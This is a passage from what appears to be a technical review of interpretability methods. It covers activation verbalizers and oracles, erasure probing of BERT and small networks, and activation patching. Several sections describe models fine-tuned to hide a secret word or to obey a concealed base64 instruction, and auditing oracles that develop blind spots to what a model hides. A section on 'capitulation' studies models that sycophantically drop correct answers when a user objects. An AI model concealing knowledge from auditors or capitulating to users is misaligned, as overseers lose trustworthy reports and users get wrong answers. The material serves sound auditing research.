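| Shuffled facts | Stereotyped facts | Patchscopes | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
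| Shuffled facts | Stereotyped facts | Trained verbalizer | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The trained verbalizer recovers each person's name from the activations and guesses the country that goes with it. The first version of the test, in which the target network had learned facts that match the stereotypes, can't distinguish this from reading the network's knowledge, because both would produce the same answers. There, the verbalizer names the right country for 72% of people, twice as often as the text-only model. When the facts are shuffled, it names the right country for only 3% of people but the stereotypical one for 94%, an even higher rate than when the target network had learned the stereotypes.

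Ministral shows how badly a text-only baseline can mislead. On stereotyped countries, the trained verbalizer scored 1.00 and the text-only model scored 0.03, but with shuffled countries the verbalizer scored 0.01. The text-only model had done poorly mainly because it refused to answer or rambled past the 20-token limit. A baseline measures what can be inferred from the text only if the model that runs it tries to answer.

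Li and colleagues reasonably attribute Patchscopes' one apparent success on the shuffled facts to guessing. It scores 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games, significantly above the text-only model, but here too it gets one try per layer of the verbalizer. Repeated guessing scores 0.19 on both, so Patchscopes is ahead by only about four of the 72 people on sports and six on board games.

With invented facts, all three methods scored 0.00 on every attribute, even though the target network had learned these facts fairly well. When Li and colleagues asked it directly, it got between 50% (board games) and 92% (music) right, while an untrained model got none. The zeros are partly due to vocabulary, since the verbalizer would have to produce "Veloria" without ever having seen the word. The shuffled version is fairer because all of its answers are familiar words.

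Neither version shows that the activations contained the facts. "My name is Mohammad Aziz" doesn't require the target network to retrieve Aziz's country, and the network may do so only when it needs to. The verbalizer also received activations from only the first 15 layers. If the country hadn't been retrieved, the 0.94 would still come from the verbalizer's own inference, but the 0.03 would be weak evidence of how well the verbalizer reads facts that the network has retrieved.

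Li and colleagues also tested retrieval with a prompt that listed a person's shuffled attributes and ended with "Their name is". Patchscopes, using a verbalizer that had learned the stereotyped version, never produced the full name from any of the last twelve layers, though it got part of the name for up to 14% of people. Li and colleagues attribute these partial successes to the two models being closely related. Inserting a late activation into the same layer of the related model lets it finish the target network's computation, and the target network was about to output a first name anyway. An auditor could have got the same information by letting the target network finish its sentence.

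The question can also conflict with the activations. Li and colleagues gave the verbalizer activations from a text about a New Zealand coin and asked for the official currency. When the question tentatively suggested the forint, the verbalizer corrected it to the New Zealand dollar. When the question said that it must be the shekel, the verbalizer agreed. An auditor who states a suspicion in the question may therefore get an answer that confirms it even when the activations don't support it.

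### When zero is the wrong expectation

In two further experiments, Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer on facts about the invented world before training it to read activations. They used 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute, so that a linear probe would have enough examples of each answer. In the first experiment, the target network had learned about all 200 people and the verbalizer about only some of them. The test covered 40 people the verbalizer had not learned about. This is a good conflict case because the verbalizer had learned the vocabulary but not these particular facts. In the second experiment, the target network was ordinary Llama 3, which had not been trained on the invented world.

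| | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target network asked directly (first experiment) | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe, target knows the facts | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Trained verbalizer, target knows the facts | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Trained verbalizer, target knows nothing | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
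| Patchscopes, target knows the facts | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Patchscopes, target knows nothing | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

In the second experiment, a faithful verbalizer should be expected to score 0 only if it has never seen the possible answers, and this one had learned them. Li and colleagues expect a score of 0 regardless, and take the actual scores, from 0.12 to 0.50, as evidence that the verbalizer outputs its own knowledge. But a verbalizer that picks one of ten foods at random is right a tenth of the time, and more often if there are fewer than ten or if some are more popular. Patchscopes gets 32 tries, one for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Its scores match those of three to seven independent guesses among ten answers, and its tries are surely not all independent.

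The trained verbalizer gets only one try, so its scores are harder to explain away. Its 0.12 on countries is about what guessing would earn, roughly a tenth, but its 0.45 on foods is well above that. It may have remembered some people's favourite foods, or one food may be much more common than the others. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the verbalizer recalled 97% of the sports it had been taught when asked directly, before it learned to read activations, and it gets 26% here. Li and colleagues' general point that a verbalizer can fill in what the target network lacks still holds, but these scores don't show how much comes from memory and how much from guessing. The rate of the most common answer, or a run with swapped activations, would help to separate them.

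The trained verbalizer averages 0.24 in the first experiment, where the target network knows the facts, and 0.27 in the second, where it doesn't. Patchscopes averages 0.35 and 0.37. Neither method scores higher when the target network knows the facts, so the first experiment gives no evidence that the verbalizer was reading that knowledge.

The probe's results don't show whether the activations contained the facts. The probe scores 0.25 on average, and Li and colleagues think its answers more likely come from the activations than from the probe itself. But it was trained on 160 people with 4,096 activations each, and a probe that always gave the most common answer could also score well above 0.10.

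### Activation oracles and fine-tuned facts

Karvonen and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion in *Activation Oracles*, claiming that their readers recover facts that fine-tuning put into a network and that are absent from the input. Part of their evidence comes from their reconstruction of the shuffled PersonaQA, since the original was not public.

| | Li and colleagues, shuffled facts | Karvonen and colleagues |
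|---|---|---|
| People | 72 | 100 |
| Target networks | Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B | Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Reader's training | LatentQA | LatentQA questions, yes-or-no classification, and prediction of nearby text |
| Activations | All tokens, average over layers 1 to 15 | All tokens, middle layer |
| Reader's score | 0.00 to 0.10, depending on the attribute | About 0.14 on the open models, 0.35 on Claude Haiku 3.5 |
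| Comparison | Text-only model, 0.00 to 0.04 | Untrained reader, about 0.05 |

In both studies, the reader was trained on the ordinary version of the model and then read a fine-tuned copy. The clearest difference between the studies is how broadly the reader was trained. On Qwen3-8B, an oracle trained only on the LatentQA questions did poorly, as Li and colleagues' verbalizer had, and adding more training tasks improved performance greatly. The results therefore don't contradict each other, because a narrowly trained verbalizer recovered almost nothing from a network with shuffled facts and a more broadly trained one recovered a little.

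A score of 0.14 may not be better than guessing. An untrained model that gets activations and a question scores about 0.05, but its guesses may be worse than a trained oracle's. Training teaches an oracle to give short, plausible answers, and shuffling doesn't change how many people like football. On questions about sport, an oracle that always answered "football" would score whatever share of the 100 people have football as their sport. A stricter control would give the trained oracle the same names and questions with activations from the ordinary model, which never learned the biographies. If its score fell well below 0.14, the difference would be due to the fine-tuned facts. The 0.35 score on Claude Haiku 3.5 is further above any plausible guessing rate, but every training mixture did about equally well on that model, so broader training can't be the reason.

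The first answer key also causes problems. The fine-tuned networks answered more than 80% of open questions correctly ("What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?") but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, close to chance. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the networks may not represent the facts robustly, which would limit any method of reading them. On the yes-or-no questions, oracles for Qwen and Llama did better than the target networks. An oracle could beat the network it reads either by extracting a fact that the network fails to use in that format or by combining a weak signal with what it has learned about which answers are plausible, and the score fits both explanations.

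The secret-word test by Karvonen and colleagues is more convincing. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) introduced the design, called Taboo, in which a model learns to describe a word without saying it. The word appears in neither the prompts nor the training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give. Karvonen and colleagues asked an oracle trained only on the ordinary model to name the secret word of each of twenty such models. It was right 21% of the time, against 4% for the best other method that inspects the network's internals. Blind guessing would almost never produce the right noun, so the answers must depend on the fine-tuned activations, as in the three-network experiment of Torrielli and colleagues.

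Another of their tests is less clean. The target network gets an instruction encoded in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and learns to obey it without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, against 52% for the best rival. Karvonen and colleagues say that none of their secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone, but this one is in the prompt in encoded form. A reader that could recover the characters and decode base64 would not need the target network to decode them.

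### Oracles that learn not to report a word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on a model that hides something can make the oracle worse at finding what the model hides. This matters because an auditor may not have a copy of a suspect model from before it began hiding things, and would then naturally train the oracle on the suspect model itself.

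In one experiment, copies of Qwen3-8B were fine-tuned to play Taboo, each with one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag and book). A separate oracle was trained on each copy's activations, and another on those of ordinary Qwen3-8B. Each oracle then had to name the copies' secret words. On copies that were trained only on the game and give hints willingly, the ordinary oracle named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a copy with the same secret. When a language model judged the answers and accepted close associations, the figures were 99%, 86% and 51%. On copies that had learned to refuse rather than hint, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

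The blind spot comes from the oracle, not the copy under test. Bersia and Gaintseva trained a copy that hides both "leaf" and "moon". The oracle trained on a leaf copy gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on a moon copy did the reverse. The failing oracles were often confident in a wrong word, so the auditor couldn't have relied on low confidence scores to detect the failures.

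The word does seem to reach the oracle. A linear probe trained on the oracle's activations near its last layers identified which of the five words was involved far more often than the one in five expected by chance. Bersia and Gaintseva warn that their similar probes on the target networks were trained and tested on examples from the same fine-tuned copies, so those probes might detect the copy rather than the word. The oracle probe could have the same problem.

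Their ablation is better evidence. They undid the oracle's fine-tuning in a few layers at a time and left the rest unchanged. Undoing it in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the secret word most, while undoing it in the early layers didn't help. The partly restored oracle could produce the word only if information about it was still reaching it, so the fine-tuning had changed what the oracle did with that information.

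Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same effect in a separate study on the forum LessWrong. They used small models with a preference for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines. An oracle built on an Italian-food model did worse than other oracles at detecting that preference, even in models that had acquired it through a different kind of training, but it could still detect the submarine fixation. The submarine oracle showed the reverse pattern. They also repeated the Taboo test on Gemma 2 9B, with similar results.

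They offer a tentative explanation. Write the activation for a prompt x as

h(x) = m + d(x),

where m is the model's average activation and d(x) is what the particular prompt adds. The oracle's training questions are all about the prompt, so the answers depend on d(x) and never on m. The oracle learns to ignore m. If the model has a quirk, something related to Italian food is present in nearly all of its activations, and no training answer ever mentions it, so the oracle learns to ignore that too. An oracle trained on the ordinary model has never learned to ignore Italian food and reports it when it appears.

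A simpler explanation is that an oracle built from a secretive model inherits its secrecy. This might explain part of the Taboo results, where even oracles trained on a different secret did worse than the ordinary one. It fits the food and submarine models poorly, because their training taught them to express the quirk, not conceal it. Both studies used models with artificial quirks, and Bersia and Gaintseva tried only one base model, so nobody yet knows how strong the effect is when a tendency develops gradually during ordinary training.

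In conflict cases, it matters whether the probe was trained before or after the target network learned the conflicting fact. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on the ordinary model, before it learned the conflicting fact, which is the favourable order. Fornasiere and colleagues recommend also testing an oracle on the same model it was trained on. They point out that when a behaviour emerges in pretraining, the phase in which a model first learns to predict text, there is no clean earlier version on which to train an oracle.

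## Erasing a property and watching what the network does

A conflict case can show that a reader's answers reflect what the target network has learned, but not whether the network uses that information. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposes testing this by deleting one property, such as each word's part of speech, from the activations and running the rest of the network without it. If the network relies on that property, it should do worse at its task.

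### The procedure

Elazar and colleagues used iterative null-space projection, a method that Ravfogel and others designed to remove bias from models. It finds the directions in the activations that linear probes use to predict the property and deletes them one probe at a time.

1. Collect the activations of many tokens at one layer and label each token with its part of speech.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the label. Its weights form a matrix W with one row per label.
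3. Project every activation onto the null space of W, which is the set of activations that W maps to zero. The probe now gives every token the same answer.
4. Train a new probe on the projected activations. If its accuracy is more than a point above the majority rate (the accuracy of always giving the most common label), project again with the new weights. Repeat until no new probe does better than that.
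5. Run the rest of the network on the edited activations and compare the output with the original output.

If the rows of W are linearly independent, the projection in step 3 is

h′ = (I − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W) h,

where I is the identity matrix. For a property with two values, a single row of weights w is enough, and the formula becomes

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

Suppose the activation is h = (2, 1) and the probe's weights are w = (3, 4). Then h·w = 10 and ‖w‖² = 25, so the edit subtracts 0.4 × (3, 4) and leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The probe's score on h′ is 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, as it would be for any activation edited this way. The edit doesn't change the part of h perpendicular to w.

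Researchers had also removed information about a property by retraining the network until a probe could no longer find it. Elazar and colleagues rejected this method because retraining changes the network whose behaviour they wanted to explain.

Deleting a large part of any layer does damage, so a drop in performance after the edit doesn't by itself show that the network used the property. Elazar and colleagues therefore added two controls, the first of which deletes the same number of randomly chosen directions. Only damage beyond what this control causes counts as evidence that the network used the property.

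The second control tests whether the erasure also removed other information. For example, a word's grammatical role correlates with its position in the sentence, so erasing the role may erase part of the position too. Elazar and colleagues restored the correct label by attaching a list of 32 numbers, unique to that label, to each edited activation, then fine-tuned the later layers. If performance recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the drop. They call this a control for selectivity, but they use the term differently from Hewitt and Liang, who defined selectivity for control tasks.

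### Parts of speech and phrase boundaries in BERT

Elazar and colleagues erased six grammatical properties, one at a time, from BERT's last layer, which holds 768 numbers per token. After each erasure, they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy was 94% before any erasure.

| Property erased | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy after erasure | After random deletion | After erasure, with the label restored |
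|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (a word's grammatical relation to another word) | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech (45 labels) | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech (12 labels) | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

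The clearest result is for coarse part of speech. Erasing it lowered word accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. BERT's last step, which turns the final activation into a word, evidently relies on something in the directions that encode part of speech.

The result for phrase boundaries was the opposite. A probe detects the start of a phrase 85% of the time, against a majority rate of 59%, so the representations contain this information. But when Elazar and colleagues erased it, BERT's accuracy at predicting words rose by a fraction of a point. They suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needs them at the last one. The probe's accuracy alone would have wrongly implied that the predictions depend on phrase boundaries in the last layer.

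They also compared probe accuracy with importance across all six properties and found almost no rank correlation (about 0.09, p = 0.871). Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, since it would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The accuracy losses do follow exactly the same order as the number of directions deleted, from the property that took the most directions to erase down to phrase ends, which took the fewest. Much of the apparent importance may therefore come from the number of directions deleted.

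Erasing dependency labels deleted 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell to 7.1%. Deleting 738 random directions also lowered it, to 12.3%. The five-point difference is very weak evidence that BERT uses dependency labels in particular. Restoring the label brought accuracy back to only 73.8%, so the erasure had also deleted other information. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge this, but still list dependency among the properties that matter for predicting words.

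A repeat of the experiment hid the target word, as in BERT's original training. Accuracy started at 57.0%. Erasing coarse part of speech reduced it to 33.3%, against 54.6% for random deletion. Erasing phrase boundaries did lower accuracy this time, by about one point. For dependency labels, the method deleted 820 directions from a layer with only 768 dimensions, so some of them must have overlapped. Erasure and random deletion both reduced accuracy to 4.67%, which is probably what BERT gets by predicting the same word every time.

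Restoring the label for the start of a phrase raised accuracy to 97.0%, above the original 94.0%, although erasing that property had not lowered accuracy. The extra training and the correct label help even without an erasure, and Elazar and colleagues measured this gain on unedited activations as three to four points. A property whose restored score only returns to 94% has therefore not quite recovered.

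### Mean projection and LEACE

Later methods delete far fewer directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer reran the BERT experiment with two of these methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), using the three properties for which they could get the original data.

Mean projection doesn't train any probes. For each label i it computes

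wᵢ = uᵢ − uᵣ,

where uᵢ is the average activation of the tokens with label i and uᵣ is the average of all the others. It then deletes those directions, one per label. LEACE also derives its directions from the labels, but comes with a proof that no linear information about the label is left. It takes more computation. Mean projection has no such proof, and a few extreme activations can shift an average enough to spoil the direction.

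| Word accuracy after deleting | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Iterative null-space projection (779, 765 and 240 directions) | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| As many random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection (41, 45 and 12 directions) | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| As many random directions | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
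| LEACE (41, 45 and 12 directions) | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| As many random directions | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

In the rerun of the original method, random deletion did more damage than targeted erasure for two of the three properties, so this run alone can't show whether BERT uses dependency labels or fine parts of speech. To erase fine parts of speech, the rerun had to remove 765 directions, compared with 585 in the original, and this difference was enough to eliminate a result that had looked convincing in 2020.

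With the two newer methods, deleting random directions has almost no effect, so almost all of the lost accuracy comes from the particular directions they delete. BERT uses all three properties at its last layer, but much less than the first experiment suggested. Erasing coarse part of speech lowers accuracy by seven points with mean projection and four with LEACE, compared with 32 in the original experiment. Dependency labels had seemed the most important, but erasing them lowers accuracy by 15 points with mean projection and seven with LEACE, compared with 29 and 23 for fine part of speech.

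Dobrzeniecka and colleagues probed the edited activations to check whether the newer methods do less damage because they erase less. After mean projection or LEACE, a probe identified the dependency label 14.3% of the time. Always guessing the most common label would score 11.4%, so hardly any linear information was left. The original method reduced the probe's accuracy to 9.7% and did far more damage to the network. The extra damage must come from other information in the deleted directions, possibly including information about the property that a linear probe can't read.

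Restoring the label supports this. It brought accuracy to between 96.6% and 96.8% for all three properties after mean projection or LEACE, but to 87.1% for dependency labels and 92.2% for fine parts of speech after the original method.

The newer methods also reduce accuracy most where one would expect. In a breakdown by word class, both mean projection and LEACE reduced accuracy on determiners, such as "the" and "a", from 88% to 21%, while accuracy on nouns fell by five points with mean projection and rose slightly with LEACE. Determiners should suffer more because knowing that the next word is a determiner leaves few candidates, whereas knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. The classes seem to contain only a few words each, so the exact figures don't mean much.

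Iterative null-space projection is still common. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 papers since 2024 that cite it without mentioning mean projection or LEACE. They recommend starting with mean projection because it takes little compute, and adding LEACE if the controls show a problem.

### Completeness and selectivity

An erasure can leave some of the property behind, or it can damage other properties. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure these failures with two scores, completeness and selectivity. To compute both, they trained a separate validation probe on different data from the probe used for the erasure, then compared the validation probe's predictions before and after the edit.

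For a property with k possible values, the completeness of an erasure is

c = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · δ(P̂, U).

P̂ is the set of probabilities that the validation probe gives to the k values after the edit. U gives every value the same probability, as the probe should if it can't distinguish them. δ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 90% and "plural" 10%, then δ = 0.4 and the completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2.

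Selectivity does the same for a property that the erasure should have left alone:

s = 1 − δ(P̂′, P′) / m.

P′ and P̂′ are the validation probe's probabilities for that other property before and after the edit, and m is the largest possible distance. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity and poor completeness, so Canby and colleagues combine the two scores into a harmonic mean, which they call reliability.

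They tested this on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", in which BERT had to choose between "locks" and "lock". They aimed to edit the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") without changing the number of the noun just before the blank ("keys"). The two often agree in ordinary text, so a validation probe for one might pick up the other. They therefore trained the validation probes on a sample in which the two were independent.

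| Edit at BERT's last layer | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative null-space projection | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (another linear erasure method) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep (pushes the activation to the opposite value) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (changes the activation to fool a nonlinear probe) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

A completeness of 0.33 means that the validation probe still gave either singular or plural an average probability of about 83%. On this measure, the two methods that delete a property are less reliable than those that replace it with another value. AlterRep, one of the replacement methods, uses the same probes as iterative null-space projection, but after deleting the property it pushes each activation to the singular or plural side.

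This may not be a fair test of deletion. Canby and colleagues trained the validation probes only on ordinary activations, and no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. An activation without grammatical number is therefore unlike anything in the probe's training data, and the probe's confident answer may be meaningless. They suggest this explanation and conclude that the problem is deleting a property at all, not the particular method used.

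They didn't retrain the validation probe after the edit because the target network isn't retrained either, and they think the right question is whether any information remains that the network can already use. This reasoning is sound for the network, but the validation probe may rely on different directions. If the network has a second copy of the property that the validation probe doesn't read, completeness can be perfect even though the network still has all the information it needs.

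### The refit check

Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that the tester should train a new probe on the edited activations before drawing any conclusion from an erasure. If the new probe recovers the property, the edit didn't remove it. Iterative null-space projection includes this check because it trains a new probe in every round, but many researchers delete only one direction and go straight to the network's output. The formula Barez and colleagues use to introduce amnesic probing also deletes only one direction.

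Jiang shows what can go wrong with a layer of two numbers. Let y be 0 or 1, and suppose that the layer stores it twice, h = (y, y). A probe learns to read the first number, so its weights are w = (1, 0). Projecting out w gives

h′ = (y, y) − y · (1, 0) = (0, y).

The old probe now gets 0 for every input and does no better than chance. A new probe with weights (0, 1) reads y perfectly, so the edit has not removed y from the layer. The effect on the network's output depends on which copy of y the network uses.

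| Network reads | Output after deleting (1, 0) | Tempting conclusion | New probe | Output after deleting both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | Fails | The network can't do the task without y | Recovers y | Fails |
| Second number | Unchanged | The network doesn't use y | Recovers y | Fails |

Both conclusions are unjustified. In the first row, the layer still contains y, and the network fails only because it reads the copy that was erased. In the second, the network uses y just as much, but the probe happened to find the copy that the network doesn't read. A second round of projection deletes (0, 1) as well, so the layer holds (0, 0) and both networks fail.

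The example depends on the probe reading just one of the copies. Most training methods penalise large weights, which would give the two identical numbers equal weight, w = (1, 1). Projecting that out deletes both copies at once:

(y, y) − (2y / 2) · (1, 1) = (0, 0).

So the example shows that deleting one direction can fail, but it takes an experiment to find out whether it usually does.

Jiang trained small four-layer networks of five types, including transformers and Mamba, an architecture that updates a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token. Each network was trained on one of three tasks. The first, parity, was to say after each bit whether the number of ones so far was odd. The second was to combine a series of swaps and rotations of three objects, and the third was to keep count of how many brackets were open. Jiang did four training runs for each combination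 of network type and task, for a total of 60.

After Jiang deleted one direction, a new probe got within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 runs. Both exceptions were Mamba networks on parity, and only one lost much accuracy. Jiang also deleted all the directions in the first probe's weights, and a new probe still recovered the property.

The networks reacted in both ways expected from the two-number example. On the bracket task, deleting one direction reduced their accuracy by close to a third, although a new probe had lost nothing. On parity and the swaps, it reduced their accuracy by at most 4.9%, which would normally suggest that they hardly used the information.

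Jiang then deleted many more directions by iterative null-space projection and compared the damage with that of an equally large random deletion. To make tasks with different chance levels comparable, he expressed the damage as

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance).

A relative drop of 1 means that the network is guessing. On parity and the swaps, the drop was between 0.78 and 0.98 for nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while random deletion caused a drop of at most 0.039. The networks relied on the erased information for most of their performance, even though it had seemed unimportant.

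Jiang repeated the experiment on two small pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on parity. The erasure lowered relative accuracy by 0.71 on Pythia and 0.89 on Mamba, while random deletion lowered it by 0.024 and 0.013. These are averages over four fine-tuning runs, which varied a lot (the standard deviation for Pythia was 0.35). The erasure was also incomplete, because Jiang stopped at 256 of the layer's 768 dimensions, when a new probe still got 54% on Pythia and 64% on Mamba (chance is 50%). He therefore treats the two drops as lower bounds on the effect of a complete erasure.

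On the bracket task, the pretrained models had the same problem as BERT's dependency labels. Pythia's relative drop was 0.92, but removing 256 random directions also produced a drop of 0.42. For the small networks, Jiang addressed this by comparing all of them after removing only 32 directions. For the transformer on brackets, removing 32 targeted directions produced a drop of 0.83, compared with 0.04 for 32 random ones. Comparing at a small size seems to me the most useful practical advice in the paper, because erasing a property completely may require removing too many directions for the result to be interpretable.

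In a Mamba network trained on parity, erasing 23 directions was enough to bring a new probe down to 51.4%, about chance, yet the network still solved the task as well as before. This is hard to explain because the erasure was in the last of four layers, leaving little computation that could have rebuilt the answer from something else. The information probably survived in a form that the linear probes missed.

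Jiang's other findings concern what to edit. The layer where a probe does best need not be the layer where a deletion does the most damage. On the bracket task, a probe on Pythia's last layer reached 98.8%, but deleting one direction hurt the model most four layers earlier, where it lowered performance by 30 points. The probe and the edit must also use exactly the same activations. Some software returns a layer's activations after a further normalisation step, while an edit changes them before that step. If the activations hardly vary between inputs along the probe's direction, deleting it changes almost nothing. This happened with the pretrained Mamba on parity, where the deletion lowered performance by 0.02%.

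### Three capitulation directions

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction that represents capitulation, where a model gives a correct answer and then switches to a wrong one because the user objects. They asked eight language models 568 factual questions and replied with objections such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

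To find the direction, the researchers took questions on which a model sometimes gave in and sometimes held firm, and averaged the difference between its activations in the two cases. They checked how well the direction separated the two cases on a question they had left out. Before collecting any data, they had set an AUC of at least 0.70 as the threshold for a usable direction. Only the three models with seven billion parameters or more reached it. The researchers then deleted the direction at every layer in two of those models and in a smaller one that had missed the threshold, and counted how often the models gave in.

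| Model | AUC of the direction | Gave in before deletion | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only the direction with the highest AUC changed the model's behaviour. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether the network uses the property the probe detects. This contradicts the BERT result, where a probe's accuracy was not predictive, but their study has three data points and the BERT study has six, so neither is conclusive. They predicted no effect for a fourth data point, Qwen2.5-14B, where the AUC was 0.720, but their budget ran out before they could test it.

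The result for Qwen2.5-7B is good evidence that the deleted direction affects whether the model gives in. It doesn't matter here whether the model holds the same information elsewhere, since the deletion did change its behaviour. It is less certain what the direction represents. The model saw each question with each type of objection only once, so whenever it gave in on one occasion and held firm on another for the same question, the objections were of different types. The direction could therefore partly encode the objection's wording. Aamir and Bin Adil checked this by computing a separate direction for each type of objection, and these were all broadly similar. They compared the deletion with deleting the failed direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A random direction in Qwen2.5-7B would have been a better comparison, though deleting single random directions did almost no damage in Jiang's networks.

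The two null results show much less. Aamir and Bin Adil didn't train a new probe on the edited activations, so we don't know whether the deletion removed the information about capitulation. Deleting a direction at every layer stops the model from writing to it again later, but it doesn't remove a second copy of the information in another direction, as in the (y, y) example. Llama-3.1-8B may therefore use its capitulation signal as much as Qwen2.5-7B does. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, even the effect on behaviour is uncertain, because the interval from −5.9 to +2.1 includes the 4.8-point drop found in Qwen2.5-7B.

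### What linear erasure cannot remove

The erasure methods above that delete a property target linear information, so they can't remove a property that the layer encodes only in a combination of values. Suppose that a layer stores two random bits, a and b, as separate numbers, the next layer computes a XOR b, and the tester wants to erase the XOR from the earlier layer. When the XOR is 0, the earlier layer holds (0, 0) or (1, 1), which average to (0.5, 0.5). When the XOR is 1, it holds (0, 1) or (1, 0), which have the same average. Mean projection deletes the direction between the two averages, but their difference is zero, so it deletes nothing. A logistic-regression probe also ends up with weights of zero, so its accuracy is at chance before any erasure.

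Elazar and colleagues say that if a probe does no better than chance, the network can't be using the information. The XOR of a and b is a counterexample, because the next layer computes it from those two numbers. The tester could remove it only by deleting a or b, which would destroy other information too.

Designing the erasure to block nonlinear probes doesn't solve the problem either. Jiang cites a 2022 experiment by Ravfogel and others, who blocked one type of nonlinear probe but found that another type could still recover the property. On his own small networks, he also compared linear probes with probes that have a hidden layer. At the layers where the property becomes readable, the hidden layer added at most 0.75 points. This is weak evidence that those layers held no nonlinear information about the property, because the linear probes already scored above 99%, which left little room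 for improvement. The gap was larger in earlier layers, about six points in the first layer of Mamba on the bracket task, which suggests that those layers hold part of the information in nonlinear form. The comparison would be more informative if it were run on the activations after erasure.

Completely erasing a property at one layer may leave the output unchanged even if the network normally uses that property. Barez and colleagues point out that the network may have redundant representations or other pathways that preserve its behaviour. For example, if the tester edits only one token's activations, a transformer can get the information from those of other tokens. A large drop in performance is also ambiguous, because the deleted directions may carry something else the network needs. Swapping activations between inputs avoids deleting anything, but it can change the output through a pathway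 that the network doesn't normally use.

Erasing a property tests whether the target network uses it, but the result doesn't by itself show how a reader reached its answer. In the two-bit network from the beginning, mean projection at the layer (a, b, c) deletes c, and the network's accuracy falls from four out of four to two out of four. This is evidence that the network uses c, but it would be the same whether an auditor relied on Reader 1, which reports c, or Reader 2, which computes the XOR from a and b. To distinguish the readers, the auditor has to run them on the erased activations, where Reader 1 gets two out of four right and Reader 2 still gets all four.

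## Swapping an internal value between two inputs

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, runs the network on one input but sets part of its activations to the values they had on a different input. Erasing a property shows whether the network's output depends on it, but not what the network uses it for, because nobody can say what the output should be when a noun has no part of speech. Swapping replaces a value with another legitimate one, so the tester can use a claim about what the swapped activations represent to predict a particular output.

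### Base, source and target variable

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. Suppose a tester suspects that the network first computes x + y, stores the result at some location L, and then adds z. This hypothesis is a small algorithm with an intermediate variable S = x + y, which is the target variable of the test. The network processes a base input, say (1, 2, 3), and the replacement value comes from a source input, say (4, 5, 6).

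1. In the algorithm, the tester sets S to its value on the source, 4 + 5 = 9. The base's z is still 3, so the algorithm gives 12.
2. The tester runs the network on the source and records the activations at L.
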